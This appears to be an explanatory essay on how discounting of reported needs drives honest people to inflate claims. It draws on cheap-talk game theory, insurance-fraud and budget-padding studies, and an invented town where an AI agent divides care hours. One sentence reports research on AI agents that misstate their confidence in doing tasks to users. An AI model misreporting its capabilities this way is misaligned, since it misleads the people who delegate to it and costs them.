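# Exaggeration equilibria: what happens when honest people inflate claims that they expect to be discounted

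## Reported needs, false claims and the discount

An exaggeration equilibrium is a stable state in which people overstate their needs, the institution giving out help discounts their claims to match, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. The idea comes from game theory, specifically the study of what one party can learn from another who knows more and may want something different. It is relevant to any institution that allocates help by reported need. For example, insurers pay for patients according to how ill their doctors report them to be, hospitals rank people on waiting lists, and suppliers divide scarce stock among the shops that order it. An institution that knows some reports are false but cannot tell which ones may discount them all. An honest person who expects this discount then has a reason to ask for more than they need.

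Frederick Mosher's 1954 book *Program Budgeting*, quoted at length in Acquisition Talk's *Why managers pad budgets and build empires* (2019), gives an early account from government budgeting. It describes a "law of anticipated reactions": an official who expects superiors to cut an estimate raises it beforehand to the most he can defend, "and sometimes beyond it". The official considers this common sense, even if outsiders call it padding. Mosher added that padding can also suit reviewers, because it lets them announce cuts that do no real damage. Honest self-protection may not be the only motive, however. Mosher also observed that an organisation's strength and security are tied to its size and funds, so an official might want a bigger budget even if nobody ever cut one.

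Similar conditions exist in humanitarian aid. *Humanitarian needs assessment and decision-making* (Darcy and Hofmann, 2003) summarised a year-long study of how donors and relief agencies judge people's needs in disasters and wars. The agencies that run relief operations also carry out most of the assessments, often to support their own funding requests, and few independent checks exist. Donors were sceptical of the assessments, and agencies doubted that donors cared much about objective evidence. Darcy and Hofmann also blamed donors' political interests and agencies' marketing. The study did not measure how far agencies overstate needs or how far donors discount them, so its evidence of mutual distrust does not establish a spiral of exaggeration and discounting.

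### Ten reports and 80 hours

In an invented example used throughout, a town gives an AI agent 80 hours of home help a week to share among ten residents. Each resident knows how many hours they need and reports a number to the agent, which cannot observe the need directly. Eight residents truthfully report needs of 4, 6, 8, 8, 10, 10, 12 and 12 hours, a total of 70. The other two need 5 hours each but report 15 each. True needs therefore total 80 hours, exactly the amount available, but reported needs total 100. The agent knows from earlier weeks that about a fifth of the reported hours are not needed, but it does not know which residents are overstating their needs.

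Each resident is a *reporter*, a person or organisation that states a need. The agent is the *receiver*, which reads the reports and decides who gets what. A *discount* is any rule by which the receiver treats a report as overstating the need, and the *discount factor* is the share of a reported amount that the receiver credits. With a factor of 0.8, a report of 10 counts as 8.

A *need-seeking reporter* wants to receive what they need and no more. "Honest" here means need-seeking. A *more-seeking reporter* always prefers a larger allocation. An *overclaimer* tries to obtain more than they need, as the two residents who report 15 do. A more-seeking resident whose conscience stops them from trying is not an overclaimer. A *literal reporter* is an honest person who states their true need even when the receiver will discount it. When the agent takes reports at face value, literal reporters cannot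 be told apart from other need-seeking reporters, because they all state their true need. When the others expect a discount, they inflate their claims to offset it, while literal reporters do not.

An AI system could plausibly have to weigh competing human reports. Developers already train language models by pooling people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this pooling usually assumes honest judgements, and proves that a single strategic contributor can degrade the results of existing methods almost without limit. Without further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to misreport gives up some performance.

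### Four ways to respond, and who pays

A receiver who suspects false claims can apply a proportional discount, subtract a flat amount from every report, cap each claim, or check claims one by one. The table shows the result of applying each method to the ten reports above, assuming nobody changes their report. Each method is set to allocate exactly 80 hours.

| Response | Honest resident who needs 4 gets | Honest resident who needs 12 gets | Overclaimer who needs 5 gets | Total shortfall of the eight honest residents |
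|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit 0.8 of each report | 3.2 | 9.6 | 12 | 14 |
| Subtract 2 hours from each report | 2 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Cap every claim at 9 hours | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Check every claim, without error | 4 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The receiver can make two kinds of error. Crediting a false claim harms whoever would otherwise have had the hours, while marking down a true claim harms the person who made it. Here the stock just covers the true needs, so every hour an overclaimer receives beyond their need leaves some honest resident an hour short.

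The rules differ in how they spread the shortfall among honest residents. A proportional discount takes a fifth from everyone. Flat subtraction takes half of what the 4-hour resident needs but only a sixth of what the 12-hour residents need. A cap spares small needs and puts the whole shortfall on the four residents with the largest. The cap also looks better in the table than it should, because the overclaimers here report more than anyone else. It would not reduce the claims of two people who needed nothing and reported 9 hours.

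Checking shifts the burden again, partly to the receiver, who spends time or money on it. Real checks are also sometimes wrong, so some of the burden falls on residents who have a true need but no paperwork to prove it.

### What an equilibrium is

All of those figures assume that the reports stay as they are. The effect of adapting is easier to see in a simpler town, where everyone is need-seeking and expects a factor of 0.8. Each resident therefore multiplies their need by 1.25. Ana, who needs 10 hours, reports 12.5 and gets 10. If she alone reported her true need, she would get 8. If the agent alone stopped discounting, it would try to hand out a quarter more hours than people need. Neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, as *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines it, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'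 strategies.

This is an exaggeration equilibrium in its mildest form. The factor of 0.8 is a *fixed-point rule*, meaning a discount that gives the best estimate of needs from the reports that the discount itself produces. It would be equally stable if everyone reported double their needs and the agent credited half, or if everyone reported truthfully and the agent credited the full amount. "Equilibrium" means only that nobody has a reason to change their behavior alone. The outcome may still be unfair or inefficient, and people may never arrive at it.

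### Talk that costs nothing

The standard starting point for studying reports of this kind is Crawford and Sobel's model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a quantity that the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that matters to both. The message is *cheap talk*, meaning that the receiver cannot check it and that sending it, whether true or false, does not directly change the sender's payoff. Farrell and Rabin stress in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such talk can still affect what people end up with, because listeners respond to it.

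How much a costless message can convey depends on what the speaker wants. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a firm must choose between a demanding and an undemanding job for a worker called Sally. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says. Sobel states the general point that when every type of sender prefers the same actions, costless messages cannot change what the receiver does. In the town, if all ten residents were more-seeking and their messages were costless, the agent could do no better than to give everyone 8 hours.

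Shared interests have the opposite effect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that when an AI system aims to maximise a person's own payoff, that person always does best by sending the honest message. The result covers one person and one assistant. An agent with 80 hours and ten claimants cannot maximise each claimant's payoff, and once it discounts every claim because of a few claimants, Ana's honest message is no longer her best one.

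In the case between these extremes, which Crawford and Sobel made famous, the sender wants somewhat more than the receiver would choose. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with a puzzle. Suppose Sally's true ability is *t* and she would like the firm to believe *t* + *b*. If the firm subtracts *c* from whatever she claims, she can claim *t* + *b* + *c*. It seems to follow that no claim can ever be credible. Farrell and Rabin argue that this reasoning wrongly assumes a message must have a precise meaning. If the firm will only ever believe one of a few broad claims about her ability, the next higher one may overstate it by more than she wants.

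Suppose a resident's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 hours, and the resident wants 2 hours more than the agent thinks right. Both sides dislike a miss in proportion to its square. Free talk can then convey at most whether the need is below or above 6 hours. The agent answers "low" with 3 hours and "high" with 13, the midpoints of the two ranges. A resident who needs exactly 6 hours would like 8, which is equally far from 3 and 13, and so is indifferent between the two words. Residents who need less prefer "low", and those who need more prefer "high". If the resident wants only 1 extra hour, free talk can distinguish up to three ranges. If the resident wants 5 extra hours, it conveys nothing about the need.

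Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model takes this form, with the sender in effect reporting only a range. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

Words in the model have no fixed meaning, which is a problem for a theory of exaggeration. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and nothing would change as long as the firm understood the code. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, shows formally that swapping the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, and adjusting the receiver's interpretation to match, produces another equilibrium.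 In such a model, "12.5" is just the word for a need of 10, so someone who says it hasn't exaggerated.

A claim can therefore be inflated only if the message has a meaning before the game starts. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts the possible messages into sets, one for each true value, so that every message in a set literally means "my type is *t*". A sender lies by choosing a message from the wrong set, and the size of the lie is the distance between the claimed and true values. Kartik then adds a *lying cost*, which is whatever a reporter loses by misstating, whether through guilt, effort or the risk of a penalty. The assumption of literal meaning is reasonably realistic, since Farrell and Rabin observe that people start from the usual sense of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the claim.

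Literal meaning also makes it possible to distinguish lying from deception. Sobel's paper on lying defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and deception as leaving the listener with worse beliefs than another message would have. When Ana reports 12.5 hours to an agent that multiplies her report by 0.8, she lies but does not deceive, because the agent correctly concludes that she needs 10 hours.

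### The claim in three links

The worry about discounting is a claim about a loop:

1. A discount makes honest people inflate their reports.
2. Inflation erodes the signal, so that a report tells the receiver less about the need.
3. Erosion brings a larger discount, and the loop starts again.

All three links are plausible, but any of them can fail. Honest people will not inflate if they do not expect the discount, or if inflating gains them nothing. Under a firm cap of 9 hours, for example, Ana gets 9 whether she reports 10 or 12.5. Some people will not inflate even when they would gain from it. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should, and they read one bargaining experiment as a sign that some people tell the truth against their own interest. But that evidence concerns lies told for gain, and a person who would never cheat for an extra hour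 may feel differently about a false number that only gets them what they need.

Inflation does not automatically destroy information. If every resident multiplies their need by 1.25, the agent can divide by 1.25 and recover every need exactly. Sobel observes more generally that lies need not block the exchange of information if they are fully anticipated. *The Confidence Game* (2026) found a similar result for AI agents that misreport how confident they are that they can do a task. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of the potential gains from delegating, while a user who knew the agents' reporting rule and had accurate beliefs about the mix of agents could recover the gains lost to exploitation.

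Those conditions are demanding, and they fail in the town if some honest residents inflate by a quarter while others report literally. A report of 10 may then come from a literal reporter who needs 10 or an inflating one who needs 8, and no single discount is right for both. This is called *pooling*, where different true needs produce the same report and the receiver cannot tell them apart. Differences in *gaming ability*, meaning how easily a reporter can inflate, have a similar effect.

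A receiver who trusts reports less should give them less weight, which is different from crediting everyone with less. If the ten reports became pure noise, the agent's best policy would be to give each resident 8 hours, and the resident who needs 4 would get twice their need. The discount factor falls as average inflation rises, because the agent has to bring a growing total of reported hours back to the same 80. A receiver can also keep the discount fixed through *commitment*, which means announcing a rule and keeping to it even when the reports received would justify another. If the agent credits 0.8 of each reported hour every week, honest residents have no further markdown to anticipate. But if the reports rise anyway, the agent's 80 hours will run out before it has served everyone.

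## Why an honest person inflates a discounted report

Ana needs 10 hours of help and wants exactly 10, but she expects the agent to credit only part of whatever she reports.

Let *n* be her need, *r* her report and *d* the discount factor, so that she receives *d* × *r* hours. Because she is need-seeking, she wants exactly *n* hours, so she should report *r* = *n*/*d*. If she needs 10 hours and the factor is 0.8, she reports 12.5. If the agent instead subtracts a flat *s* hours from every report, she should report *n* + *s*, which is 12 when the agent subtracts 2. Under either rule, the only report that gets her the hours she needs is higher than her true need.

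| True need | Honest report when the agent credits 0.8 | Honest report when the agent subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (25% above need) | 6 (50% above need) |
| 10 | 12.5 (25%) | 12 (20%) |
| 12 | 15 (25%) | 14 (17%) |

To offset a proportional discount, a person has to inflate the claim by a larger percentage than the agent will cut, because the agent cuts the padding too. Someone who expects a 20% cut has to add 25%, someone who expects a 50% cut has to double the claim, and someone who expects an 80% cut has to claim five times what they need. If the agent instead subtracts a fixed number of hours, everyone has to add that same number, which inflates small claims by the largest percentage.

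The bottom row shows a problem for the agent. In the original example, two overclaimers need 5 hours each and report 15. Once honest residents adjust to a factor of 0.8, those who need 12 hours also report 15, so the agent can't tell the two groups apart by their reports.

Ana bases her report on the discount she expects, but the agent may apply a different one. If she reports 12.5 and the agent takes her at her word, she gets 2.5 hours too many. If the agent credits only 0.6 of her report, she gets 7.5. Suppose she thinks factors of 0.6 and 1 are equally likely, and her dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the error. The average factor is still 0.8, but her best report falls to about 11.8, because a larger claim widens the gap between the two possible outcomes. If having too few hours is much worse for her than having too many, she will report more than 11.8. To be sure of 10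 hours she must report 16.7, and if the agent then credits her in full, she gets 6.7 hours more than she needs.

### The same discount and a greedier reporter

A resident who wants more hours cares how much each extra hour claimed adds to the total. If the claim is multiplied by 0.8, each extra hour adds 0.8 of an hour. If a fixed amount is subtracted instead, each extra hour adds a full hour once the claim exceeds that amount.

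Suppose this resident gains 10 points from each hour of help and loses 9 points, in guilt and risk, for each hour they exaggerate. If the agent takes reports at face value, they gain more than they lose, so they exaggerate. If the agent credits 80% of the hours claimed, an extra hour claimed brings only 8 points, so they stop. If the agent instead subtracts a fixed 2 hours, an extra hour claimed still brings 10 points, so they still exaggerate. A proportional discount can therefore restrain someone who always wants more help, while also giving Ana her reason to inflate. If the resident loses nothing by lying, neither discount restrains them, and they report the highest number the agent will accept.

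The same arithmetic applies to Ana if she minds a false statement as much. By overstating by 2.5 hours, she would lose 22.5 points and gain 2 hours that she needs, worth 20 points, so she would report the true number. The claim that discounts make honest people inflate therefore assumes that they mind a false number less when it only gets them what they need.

A discount leaves the more-seeking resident with fewer hours, which can make the next hour worth more to them. If the value of help falls quickly as they get more of it, they may respond to a deeper discount by claiming more, just as Ana does. Reports that rise with the discount are therefore weak evidence of honest motives. A claim that stops growing once the credited amount covers the need is stronger evidence.

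### Lying without deceiving

In Sobel's terms, Ana's report of 12.5 is a lie that does not deceive. He compares such claims to sellers' praise of their products and to letters of recommendation that overstate a candidate's abilities. People sometimes call this puffery.

Sobel's definition of deception has the odd consequence that a literally true report can be deceptive. If Ana needs 10 and reports 10, the agent concludes that she needs 8, whereas a report of 12.5 would have led it to the truth. Her true report is deceptive if she knows about the discount, because Sobel judges deception by the speaker's own understanding of how the listener will respond. It is also what he calls damaging, because it leads the agent to a worse decision. Few people would accept that Ana deceives anyone by correctly answering the agent's question, so the definition is a poor guide to blame, though it is useful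 for tracking information.

Under other definitions, Ana is not lying at all. Sobel cites philosophers who count a false statement as a lie only if the speaker means to deceive, and Ana means to be understood correctly. Ordinary usage seems stricter. Sobel describes a study by Coleman and Kay in which people judged eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

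Ana's defence fails with any receiver who does not discount. A new caseworker may take her 12.5 hours literally, and so may a planner who adds up reported hours to decide how many carers the town should hire. Sobel discusses a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which some receivers believe whatever they hear. The messages that correctly inform the other receivers deceive these credulous ones.

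Inflation also hurts literal reporters. Suppose that everyone is need-seeking and the stock exactly covers all needs. Residents who inflate by a quarter account for half of the needed hours, and literal reporters account for the other half. Reported hours then total 112.5% of the stock, so the agent has to multiply each report by 0.89. A literal reporter who needs 10 hours gets 8.9, while an inflater with the same need gets 11.1. Ana's own report barely changes the factor, but the combined reports of people who reason as she does determine it.

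### Deductibles and padded claims

Most of the evidence comes from situations where reporters gain from every extra unit they receive, so it is hard to tell honest compensation from opportunism. An experimenter could separate the two by rewarding people for receiving exactly what they need, penalising any excess, and varying the discount.

Car insurance deductibles show exactly how much a driver would have to inflate a claim to offset a known reduction. The insurer pays the reported loss minus the deductible, so a driver who wants the whole loss covered and nothing more would add $250 to a claim under a $250 deductible and $500 under a $500 one. A deductible differs from a discount in the sense used here because the insurer is not presuming that the driver exaggerates. The driver agreed to bear that part of the loss when buying the policy, so a driver who pads a claim to recover it gets more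 than the contract promised.

Dionne and Gagné (2001), in *Deductible contracts against fraudulent claims*, used claims filed with 20 insurers in Quebec after car accidents in 1992. Simply comparing average claims would have misled them, because people with large deductibles don't report small losses. If three drivers have losses of $300, $1,000 and $2,000, all three gain from claiming under a $250 deductible, and the average claim is $1,100. Under a $500 deductible, the first driver doesn't claim, and the average rises to $1,500 even though nobody has lied.

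To correct for this, Dionne and Gagné jointly estimated one equation for the size of the loss and another for the threshold above which a driver decides to claim, which researchers cannot observe directly. After the correction, larger deductibles still went with larger reported losses, at least in accidents involving no other vehicle, where witnesses were less likely.

Dionne (2012), in *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud*, reports that when there were no witnesses, drivers with a $500 deductible claimed losses between 24.6% and 31.8% higher than drivers with a $250 deductible. On the average reported loss of $2,552.65, that comes to between $628 and $812, whereas fully compensating for the larger deductible would have added only $250. Dionne concludes that drivers who decide to defraud try both to recover the deductible and to make a profit. The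 size of the gap is evidence of opportunism, but it is an average. Some drivers may have added nothing, others just enough to cover the deductible, and a few may have added thousands.

Drivers choose their deductibles, so the two groups might have differed from the start. Dionne answers that such a difference should also have appeared in accidents with witnesses, and it did not. Insurers might also have checked the unwitnessed claims more closely. If they did, they still missed a good deal of padding, since an effect remained. This fits an earlier finding that insurers detected only a third of fraud when they audited.

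Dionne also describes a result from policies that pay for a brand-new car if the insured one is stolen during its first two years, with no deductible for a total theft. The payment exceeds the old car's value by a growing amount as the two years pass. Dionne and Gagné found in 2002 that total thefts were linked to this coverage only when it was about to expire. If the coverage had attracted drivers at higher risk, the link should have appeared from the beginning. If it had made drivers careless, partial thefts should have risen too. The pattern fits better with thefts staged by opportunistic owners, who had no markdown to make up for.

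Deductibles also affect what people consider fair. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Ethicality of Insurance Claim Fraud* (Miyazaki, 2008), participants who considered a higher deductible saw padding a claim as fairer to the insurer and less unethical, and proposed larger claim awards. The effect was weaker among people who scored higher on a scale of consumer ethics, which fits poorly with the idea that discounts corrupt honest people in particular. But a scrupulous person may feel bound by a deductible they agreed to and not by a markdown that someone imposes out of suspicion.

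The Insurance Research Council has asked Americans separately whether it is acceptable to pad an insurance claim to make up for past premiums and to recover a deductible. In its 2013 results, 18% accepted padding to make up for premiums paid in earlier years without claims, according to Claims Journal (2013). Such padding does not respond to a discount, because premiums pay for cover and the insurer has not cut anything from the current claim. Acceptance of padding to recover a deductible was lower in 2013 than in 2002, when it was 33%. In 2000 it was higher than in any year before 1997, according to Insurance Journal (2000). These surveys measure attitudes, and people who tolerate padding may never do it.

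Bourgeon and Picard (2012), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, study a case closer to a real discount on honest people. Insurers sometimes use the small print to cut payments to claimants whose good faith they don't dispute, and policyholders cite such cuts to justify fraud. In the model, insurers still have a reason to make these cuts. An insurer that cannot commit to checking claims will check only when checking is profitable. If a check can also reveal grounds for cutting an honest claim, checking is profitable even when fraud is rarer, so the equilibrium level of fraud is lower.

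Suppose accidents have a 10% chance of happening, the insurer pays $1,000 for each, and a check costs $200. In Bourgeon and Picard's equilibrium, 2.8% of the people without an accident then file a false claim. If the insurer pays 10% less on average for the honest claims it checks, the figure falls to 1.4%. In the model, paying somewhat less remains worthwhile even when it makes people less morally reluctant to commit fraud. But dishonest people in the model invent accidents, and honest people never inflate their claims, so it covers the excuse that a discount gives dishonest people but not Ana's problem.

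### Budgets that a superior can reject

The officials Mosher described padded their estimates because they expected their superiors to cut them. Accounting researchers have reproduced part of that situation in the laboratory. A participant playing a manager privately knows what a project costs, requests a budget, and benefits from any excess, which accountants call slack. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser, 2001) found that many managers did not take all the slack they could have. Because the slack is a private gain, the result measures restraint in people who have a reason to want more. How people seeking only what they need would act if they expected a cut remains an open question.

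People may think about a request differently when someone has the power to reject it. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) tested whether managers build less slack into their budgets when they have to state the cost as a fact. When a superior could reject the budget, the requirement made no difference. They took this to support the view that budgeting is essentially free of ethical considerations. On that reading, a request to a boss who can refuse it is an opening bid in a negotiation, which few people consider a lie.

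A later paper, *The robustness of honesty effects on budget proposals*, disputes this. Its two experiments used the same method and found that honesty still had a strong effect on slack when the superior could reject the budget. In one, subordinates did not know the superior's relative pay, which made the fairness of the split less prominent. In the other, the superior could set the subordinate's salary, which made it more natural to return a favour. So the earlier result may have reflected competing concerns about fairness more than an absence of ethics.

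A manager who wants only what they need has a reason to ask for more if they expect the request to be marked down. If the request might instead be rejected outright, padding it raises the risk of getting nothing, so even a selfish manager has a reason to ask for less.

Being overruled can itself make people less honest. *Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Budgetary Misreporting* reports an experiment in which honesty was highest when subordinates had full influence over their approved budgets, and lower when they expected a say and did not get one. The researchers had predicted that such people would seek redress through less honest reports. Someone with a grievance may go beyond compensation and try to recover more than they lost.

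People may also inflate a report because they have an excuse for doing so. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared in the slack because, they argued, a lie that helps colleagues is easier to justify. Someone who inflates a request only to get what they need has a similar excuse, though the experiments did not test that case.

### How far people avoid lying

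Some people would not inflate a claim whatever excuse they had. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 72 studies of more than 32,000 people in 43 countries. In these experiments, participants privately observe a random outcome, such as a die roll, and earn more for reporting some outcomes than others. Nobody can prove that a particular participant lied, but researchers can compare the whole group's reports with the known odds. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This share changed little when the stakes rose 500-fold or when participants repeated the task up to 50 times.

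Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with over 1,600 people to find out why. Almost all of the 22 models they considered did not fit the evidence. The evidence fitted a combination of a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest. People overstated less when the experimenter could see the true outcome. When the chance of drawing the better-paid outcome rose from 10% to 60%, the share who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points, plausibly because the claim was less suspicious.

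Ana's wish to be honest keeps her reporting 10 hours whatever the agent does. Her wish to look honest may restrain her less in a town where everyone expects inflated reports, because a report of 12.5 hours no longer makes her stand out.

Simple imitation seems a less likely cause. Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs about how often other people reported the better-paid outcome by more than 20 percentage points, and the participants' own reports did not change significantly. But other people's lies did not harm those participants, whereas in the town they lower the factor the agent applies to Ana. The experiments also tested lies for gain, so they probably understate how readily people would lie to avoid a loss they consider unfair.

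### When honesty leads to understatement

An honest person can also have a reason to shade a report the other way. In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser has useful information and wants the decision-maker to choose well, but the decision-maker suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one option. If she honestly recommends that option, she seems more likely to be biased, and her later advice carries less weight. She may therefore recommend against it even when her information supports it. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. Wanting her good advice to count next time is enough to make her care about her reputation.

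Suppose that caseworkers tell the agent whether each resident's need is high or low. Half of the caseworkers are biased and always say "high". The rest tell the truth, and half of the residents have high needs. Only a third of the "high" reports then come from unbiased caseworkers, but all of the "low" reports do. An unbiased caseworker who truthfully says "high" therefore lowers the agent's confidence that they are unbiased from a half to a third, while a false "low" would raise it to certainty. If some unbiased caseworkers give in to the temptation to say "low" falsely, "high" becomes an even stronger sign of bias.

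People seem to dislike looking like liars. In a common version of the die experiment, a five pays the most, yet some participants lie and report a four. Fries (2023), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, attributes this to people's wish to appear to have good character. Fewer liars choose four, so a four draws less suspicion. Fries also cites an experiment by Bašić and Quercia in which observers were less willing to lend to or employ participants who had reported high payoffs.

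These participants still reported more than the truth, so they do not confirm Morris's prediction. Abeler and colleagues found nobody who understated an outcome that the experimenter could see. But understating a visible outcome could hardly have earned anyone a reputation for honesty, and no later decision depended on whether the experimenter trusted them. Morris's adviser can earn such a reputation by understating, and later decisions do depend on whether the adviser is trusted.

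Ana has a reason to inflate if the agent marks down every claim at the same rate, but she may do better by understating if it discounts larger claims more heavily. Suppose the agent credits claims of up to 10 hours in full but halves anything larger. A resident who needs 12 hours gets 6 by telling the truth, 12 by reporting 24, and 10 by reporting 10. Someone who dislikes lying may well prefer understating by 2 hours to overstating by 12. The agent then credits the 10 hours in full and has no way of knowing that the resident needs 2 more.

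## How discounting and inflation feed each other

When honest residents raise their claims to offset a discount, the total grows and the agent has to choose a new factor, to which the residents then respond. Aaron Wildavsky described this exchange in American government in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). Agencies pad their requests because they expect reviewers to cut them, and reviewers cut because they expect padding. Mosher had described the agencies' side ten years earlier, in the passage quoted by Acquisition Talk.

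Padding is still the most common tactic for getting more money out of a budget, according to *Budget Games* (2025), from the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), a professional body for American state and local finance officials. Kavanagh, Dutcher and Corbett (2025) define padding as asking for more money than a department needs, which covers people with quite different aims. In *The Keys to a Healthy City Finance Department*, a Strong Towns podcast interview, the host imagines running a streets department that needs $2.5 million and asking for $2.8 million because he expects the request to be cut to what he needs. Shayne Kavanagh, who manages the association's research, agrees that this is padding, but he had earlier compared padding to a negotiator who opens high and ends up with more than he would have settled for. A reviewer looking at a request for $2.8 million cannot tell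 whether the person who wrote it is need-seeking, like the streets manager, or more-seeking, like the negotiator.

Kavanagh also calls padding a form of self-insurance, because departments cannot foresee all their costs. Suppose ten departments each add $100,000 in case of a bad year, and each independently has a one in ten chance of having one. Together they hold $1 million, but a shared reserve of $300,000 would be enough about 99% of the time. Kavanagh reports that several local governments have saved millions of dollars by pooling their departments' reserves. A reviewer who cuts the padding without setting up a shared reserve leaves the departments exposed to unforeseen costs.

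### A town that adjusts every week

A small model of an imaginary town shows what can happen when discounts and claims respond to each other. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

The town now has 100 residents, who need between 4 and 12 hours of help a week and 8 on average. The agent has 800 hours to give out, exactly what they need. Eighty residents are need-seeking, and the other 20 are overclaimers who each want double their need. Needs follow the same distribution in both groups and stay the same from week to week. Each week has three steps:

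1. Residents send in their reports, expecting the agent to apply last week's discount factor again.
2. The agent adds up the reports and chooses a factor *d* that brings the credited hours to 800, so that the average credited need equals the average true need.
3. The agent hands out the hours, and the residents see the new factor.

Let *m* be average inflation, meaning the total hours reported divided by the total hours needed. The agent's rule is then *d* = 1/*m*.

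In the first week, nobody expects a discount. Honest residents report 640 hours and overclaimers report 320, for a total of 960. Average inflation is therefore 1.2 and the factor is 0.83. Honest residents get 83% of what they need, and overclaimers get 167%. Ana, who needs 10 hours, gets 8.3.

The agent can arrive at this factor without suspecting anybody, since dividing 800 hours in proportion to the claims would produce the same allocations. The model does assume that the agent knows the town's total need, which is a strong assumption when the agent cannot observe any single person's need.

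### Case 1: everyone compensates in full

In the second week, Ana divides her need by 0.83 and reports 12 hours. The overclaimers do the same with the amount they want, which is double their need. Every report is now 1.2 times as large as before, so the total rises to 1,152 hours and the agent lowers the factor to 0.69. Ana again gets 8.3 hours.

This repeats every week. If last week's average inflation was *m*, honest residents report *m* times their need and overclaimers report 2*m* times theirs, so the new average is 0.8*m* + 0.4*m*, or 1.2*m*. By the tenth week, the average report is about 6.2 times the true need. Ana reports nearly 52 hours that week and still gets 8.3 hours, while an overclaimer with the same need reports 103 and still gets 16.7.

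No discount factor can end the growth, because the residents together want 960 hours and the agent has only 800. In each round, the residents inflate their reports to make up the shortfall, the agent discounts them further, and the residents fall short by the same proportion. If only 5% of the residents were overclaimers, reports would grow by 5% a week instead of 20%. If the agent had 960 hours, it could grant every first report in full and the growth would never begin.

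Reports grow faster when residents look ahead. Suppose all the residents, honest or not, notice that the factor keeps falling by a sixth and add enough to cover the next fall as well. Reports then grow by 44% a week, and honest residents still get 83%.

The factor keeps falling, yet the agent loses no information about who needs more than whom, because every report grows by the same multiple. The first week's reports were already imperfect, since an overclaimer who needed 5 hours looked just like Ana, but nine more weeks of inflation don't make the reports any less informative.

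The reports become useless for judging how much help the town needs in total. If an epidemic raised everyone's need by a fifth, the reports would rise just as they do in a week of ordinary inflation, so the town council could not tell from them whether to pay for more hours.

Claims can grow without limit only if people can state any number without consequence. By the twelfth week, an overclaimer who needs 12 hours of help a week would be claiming 178, ten more than the week contains. Long before then, some residents would presumably feel foolish or the agent would start refusing forms.

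### When the suspicion is wrong

The same figures can arise in a town with no overclaimers. Suppose all 100 residents are need-seeking and truthfully report a total of 800 hours, but the agent wrongly believes that a sixth of this is padding. It credits 667 hours, so everyone gets 83% of what they need. The next week they all multiply their claims by 1.2. The agent still believes the town needs only 667 hours, so it cuts the claims back to that total. Reports again grow by 20% a week, and the agent can take the growth as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

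Friedman's dissertation on budgeting in Michigan cities contains a disagreement of this kind. City executives believed that departments padded their requests, while Friedman thought departments asked for more because they were advocates for their programmes. He found that executives cut more from larger requests but still recommended more money for them. A proportional discount would produce this pattern. If executives recommended 80% of every request, a $10 million request would lose $2 million and a $20 million request would lose $4 million, but the larger request would still bring in twice as much. The pattern doesn't establish whether the executives were right about padding, because executives who were wrong about it would produce the same pattern by discounting in the same way.

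Some local governments stop the exchange by funding core services without requests from departments. Kavanagh describes target-based budgeting, in which the finance officer forecasts revenue and gives each department a fixed sum for its core services. These sums together take up around 90% of the money, and padding can't increase them. Departments compete for the remaining 10% with proposals to elected officials, and could still pad those proposals. Kavanagh concedes that elected officials lose their say over what counts as a core service. Setting a fixed sum requires knowing roughly what a department needs before it asks, and the agent in the town has no such knowledge about Ana.

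### Case 2: overclaimers stop at double

Now suppose that overclaimers never state more than twice their true need, because they fear being caught if they go further. They report double every week, while honest residents still compensate for the previous week's discount. The new average inflation is then *m*′ = 0.8*m* + 0.4, so the average moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards 2 each week.

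| Week | Average inflation, no limit on overclaimers | Average inflation, overclaimers stop at double | Honest residents get, with that limit | Overclaimers get, with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 83% | 167% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 88% | 147% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 91% | 134% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.67 | 95% | 120% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1.89 | 99% | 106% |
| Long run | no limit | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |

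In the long run everyone reports double, the agent credits half, and all 100 residents get exactly what they need, which is a surprisingly good outcome for an exaggeration equilibrium. The overclaimers had an advantage only because they exaggerated more than other people. When honest residents catch up, the advantage disappears and the agent can infer every need correctly. Here honest inflation makes the reports reliable again, which is the opposite of what people who worry about discounting would expect. But this takes time, and Ana goes short by about 6 hours in total over the first ten weeks.

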